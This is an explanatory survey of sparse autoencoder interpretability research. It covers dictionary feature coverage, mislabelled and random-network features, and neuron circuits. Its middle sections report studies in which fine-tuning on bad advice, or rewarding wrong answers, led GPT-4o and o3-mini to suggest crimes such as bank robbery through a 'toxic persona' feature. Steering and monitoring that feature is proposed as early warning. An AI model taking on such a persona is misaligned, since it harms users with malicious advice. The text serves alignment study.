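Sonnet can name all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in text. A concept had an even chance of having one if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. For a dictionary with 12 million working features, that is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features to have the same chance.

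The dictionary's size also changes what counts as a feature. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Sonnet can represent a rare concept through several broader features, much as CLIP recognised San Francisco without a unit for it. Templeton and colleagues think they were orders of magnitude short of a full list of features. They expect that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take far more computation than training Sonnet did.

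### From bad car advice to robbing a bank

When researchers manually amplified Sonnet's features for flattery and insecure code, the model's behaviour changed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied a feature that ordinary training amplified. Betley and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment.

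Wang and colleagues tested whether training on other kinds of bad advice also leads a model to make malicious or illegal suggestions. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 questions that might draw out such suggestions. Training on wrong answers from any of the fields produced them, but training on correct answers did not. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

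To find out what had changed inside the model, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using some of its pretraining text. They then took these steps:

1. They measured each feature's average activity on the 44 questions, before and after the bad training.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had increased, and kept the top 1,000.
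3. They steered the original model with each of these, and kept the ten that produced the most malicious answers without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
4. They looked at the texts that activated those ten.

The most effective feature fires on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. It also fires on jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) that ask the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Many of the other nine relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

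Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the badly trained copies suppressed such answers. The feature's activity also increased more in every misaligned copy than in any aligned one. Because the researchers chose the feature from 1,000 candidates by its effect on these same questions, the measured steering effect is probably somewhat inflated. But a feature chosen by luck would be unlikely to work both when added and when subtracted, and across models trained on different subjects.

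The feature is only part of the explanation. Steering with it produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did produce them. Each kind of bad training also activated its own mixture of the ten features.

### Why a villain lowers the loss

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice. On this view, the probability of an answer is a weighted average of its probabilities under each character, much as next-word prediction averages over the possible writers of a text.

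Suppose, using invented numbers, that a helpful character gives bad car advice 1% of the time and a villain 90% of the time. If the villain starts with a weight of 0.1%, the model gives bad advice about 1.1% of the time. Raising the villain's weight to 90% increases this to about 81%. This single change improves the model's fit to all 6,000 wrong answers, but it also makes the model more likely to answer as the villain would on other subjects, such as how to get money quickly.

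The model could instead learn to give bad advice only about cars, and this arithmetic doesn't show which change is easier. A reinforcement learning experiment offers some support for the idea that training can easily produce the villain persona. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini using only a score that rewarded wrong answers. The score supplies much less information than 6,000 written examples, yet training on it also produced broad misalignment. The misaligned versions sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" or similar persona in their written reasoning.

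Later work supports the claim that the character comes from pretraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts persona directions before any misaligned training and tests them against an equal number of random directions. This rules out one objection to the OpenAI study, that comparing a model before and after the training could lead researchers to mistake a by-product for the cause.

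Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the OpenAI approach on four open models. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models back nearly to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for those most closely connected to the features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is good evidence about what the features represent. Showing that the stories caused the features would require training a model without those stories, much as Google's researchers removed faces from their training images.

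### Repair and early warning

Wang and colleagues found that they could easily realign a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After they fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers, a single ambiguous case, still counted as misaligned. Fine-tuning on a similarly small amount of correct health advice left 0.5% of answers misaligned.

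The second repair was less complete than its scores indicated. After longer training, the copy repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the copy repaired with secure code. Good advice on another subject may mostly suppress the villain persona without undoing what the model learned about code.

Monitoring the toxic persona feature may also give developers early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature became clearly more active with only 5% bad examples, when the model still scored zero on the 44-question test for misalignment.

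### A coffee feature that fires on coffins

All of this depends on the features' labels being roughly accurate. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They used public autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

The first experiments reproduced the basic results. A coffee feature in layer 18 fired on coffee in English, German and Japanese. Turning it up changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. More abstract features, such as one for sadness and regret, also behaved as labelled.

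Other labels were wrong. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" fired on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers turned it down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as Morocco also fired on "morsel" and "morals". One labelled as drinks fired after "cup of", even when the next word was "poison", but not on the word "coffee" by itself. Another, labelled as climate change, was active on almost 97% of tokens.

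In the coffin example, the feature is consistent and only its label is wrong. It fires on "coff", and turning it down suppresses "coff". The top examples were presumably mostly about coffee, which would explain the labelling model's mistake. A feature for a word fragment is also not very surprising near the end of a network, where the model selects its next token. But someone who relied on the label to control what a model says about coffee could unintentionally change what it says about coffins.

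Steering was unreliable as well. With a tennis feature at strength 1, the model's stated favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at strength 2. With a feature about coffee and health, the model named coffee at strength 5 but named tea first at strengths 6 and 8, and by 8 its grammar had begun to break down. When the researchers turned up a feature for pigeons and asked for an example of a bird, the model answered "American Robin" at every strength they tried.

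Ronge and colleagues looked for failures and don't estimate how common they are. They fixed the random seed, so the switch to soccer may only mean that a small nudge changed a close choice between words. Their autoencoders were also far smaller than Anthropic's, so more concepts may share a feature. The examples are still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use steering as a safety measure, because a feature's label doesn't show whether the feature is dependable. Ronge and colleagues recommend studying what a feature does to the output before asking what it represents, and the Kobe Bryant example supports this advice.

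### Readable features from random networks

Features can look meaningful even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Google's team used the same kind of control for its face unit.

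For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation and then used it to judge whether the feature had fired on marked words in new texts. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random input, so that no word had a consistent representation. The scores fell nearly to chance.

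The last control suggests why random networks do so well. A random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for the word "bridge", and a language model can easily explain it. The score measures how well an explanation fits the feature, not whether the feature required training.

Heap and colleagues also found a difference between the networks. For each feature, they calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activity that fell on each distinct token $t$, and then the entropy:

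$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "bridge" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as expected if features become more abstract, but stayed low in random models. Sonnet's code error feature, which fires on many kinds of bug in three programming languages but not on an English typo, would be very hard to explain as a product of random weights. The finding mainly undermines average scores for whole dictionaries. It doesn't affect the steering results, because a random network writes nonsense with or without steering.

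In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on identifying concepts from single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts, for example making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other knowledge of the city.

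The factual edits test influence, so this result is harder to dismiss than Heap's. But a limit of 0.8 still allows a lot of learning. For example, the direction $d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u$ meets the limit, where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any learned direction at right angles to $r$. Its similarity with $u$ is 0.6. The differences were larger when Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely. Explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6 in another. Only the test of identifying concepts still showed no difference, with learned and frozen directions both scoring 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

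Another test used artificial activations whose true features were known. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder all reached an explained variance of about 0.71 on these activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

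Sonnet's dictionaries had a similar explained variance, which does not guarantee that they contain the features Sonnet uses. The bias towards common features also fits what Templeton and colleagues found with the London boroughs. This bias is a particular problem for anyone searching for unintended features, because rare shortcuts are among the things the method is most likely to miss.

### Single units or learned directions

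Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because they believed individual neurons were too hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons of the two measured the wrong quantities.

In an MLP layer, each unit passes its value through a nonlinear function. A matrix then mixes the units' values, and the result is added to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons used the values after this mixing, so no value corresponded to a single unit. Arora and colleagues used the units' values before mixing, along with a better way of estimating each unit's influence.

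They tested this on grammar in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They looked for a circuit, a small set of units that is enough to produce the preference, and replaced every unit outside it with its average. If $m$ is the right verb's lead over the wrong one, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$F=\frac{m_{\text{circuit}}-m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}}-m_{\text{none}}}$$

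where $m_{\text{none}}$ is the lead when every unit has its average value. If the full model has a lead of 4, the circuit has 3.6 and the average gives 0, the faithfulness is 0.9. Using units from before the mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. With the better estimates of influence, about 200 units were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, which was as good as a circuit made of autoencoder features.

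They also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 influential units, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" unit changed the answer from the capital to the state.

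Anthropic's comparison with random units need not contradict this, because the two results measure different things. Arora and colleagues counted how many units a task needs, while Templeton and colleagues asked how easily a person or a model can interpret a unit picked at random. A unit can be important for verbs and still respond to unrelated things in other contexts. The Dallas example fits both findings, since the labelled groups include only 23 of the 257 units. Arora and colleagues say that their circuits still have too many units for a person to interpret easily.

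Single units have practical advantages, since they need no extra training and leave no part of the layer unexplained. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing any new kind of dictionary with single units. It would be useful to repeat the search for the toxic persona on GPT-4o's own units and see whether any of them separates the misaligned copies as cleanly.

### Where the method stands in 2026

The critics do not reject sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate the method, not the method itself. Heap and colleagues call the usual scores useful but insufficient, and recommend routinely using a random network as a control. Anthropic's team had already conceded in 2024 that they had no true list of features to check against. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also says it does not show that any of its features are useful for safety.

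The main argument for the method is that it finds good hypotheses quickly. Wang and colleagues report that it led them to the features behind emergent misalignment faster than simpler methods and gave consistent results across models trained on different bad advice. The 2026 work on four open models makes it less likely that these results are peculiar to GPT-4o.

Researchers who already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples may not need a dictionary. Arora and colleagues cite studies in which supervised methods often did better. Templeton and colleagues, however, had only a few positive and negative examples. When they subtracted the average activations for the negative examples from the average for the positive ones, the resulting direction usually did not steer Sonnet as expected, even where a feature from the dictionary did.

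It is less clear whether the method can find a problem that nobody has noticed. Wang and colleagues knew that their models were misaligned and had questions that revealed it. When they ranked the features using only the fine-tuning text, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had increased most, so someone who read the top examples for each might have spotted them. But the researchers still needed the questions to show which of those features made the models misbehave.
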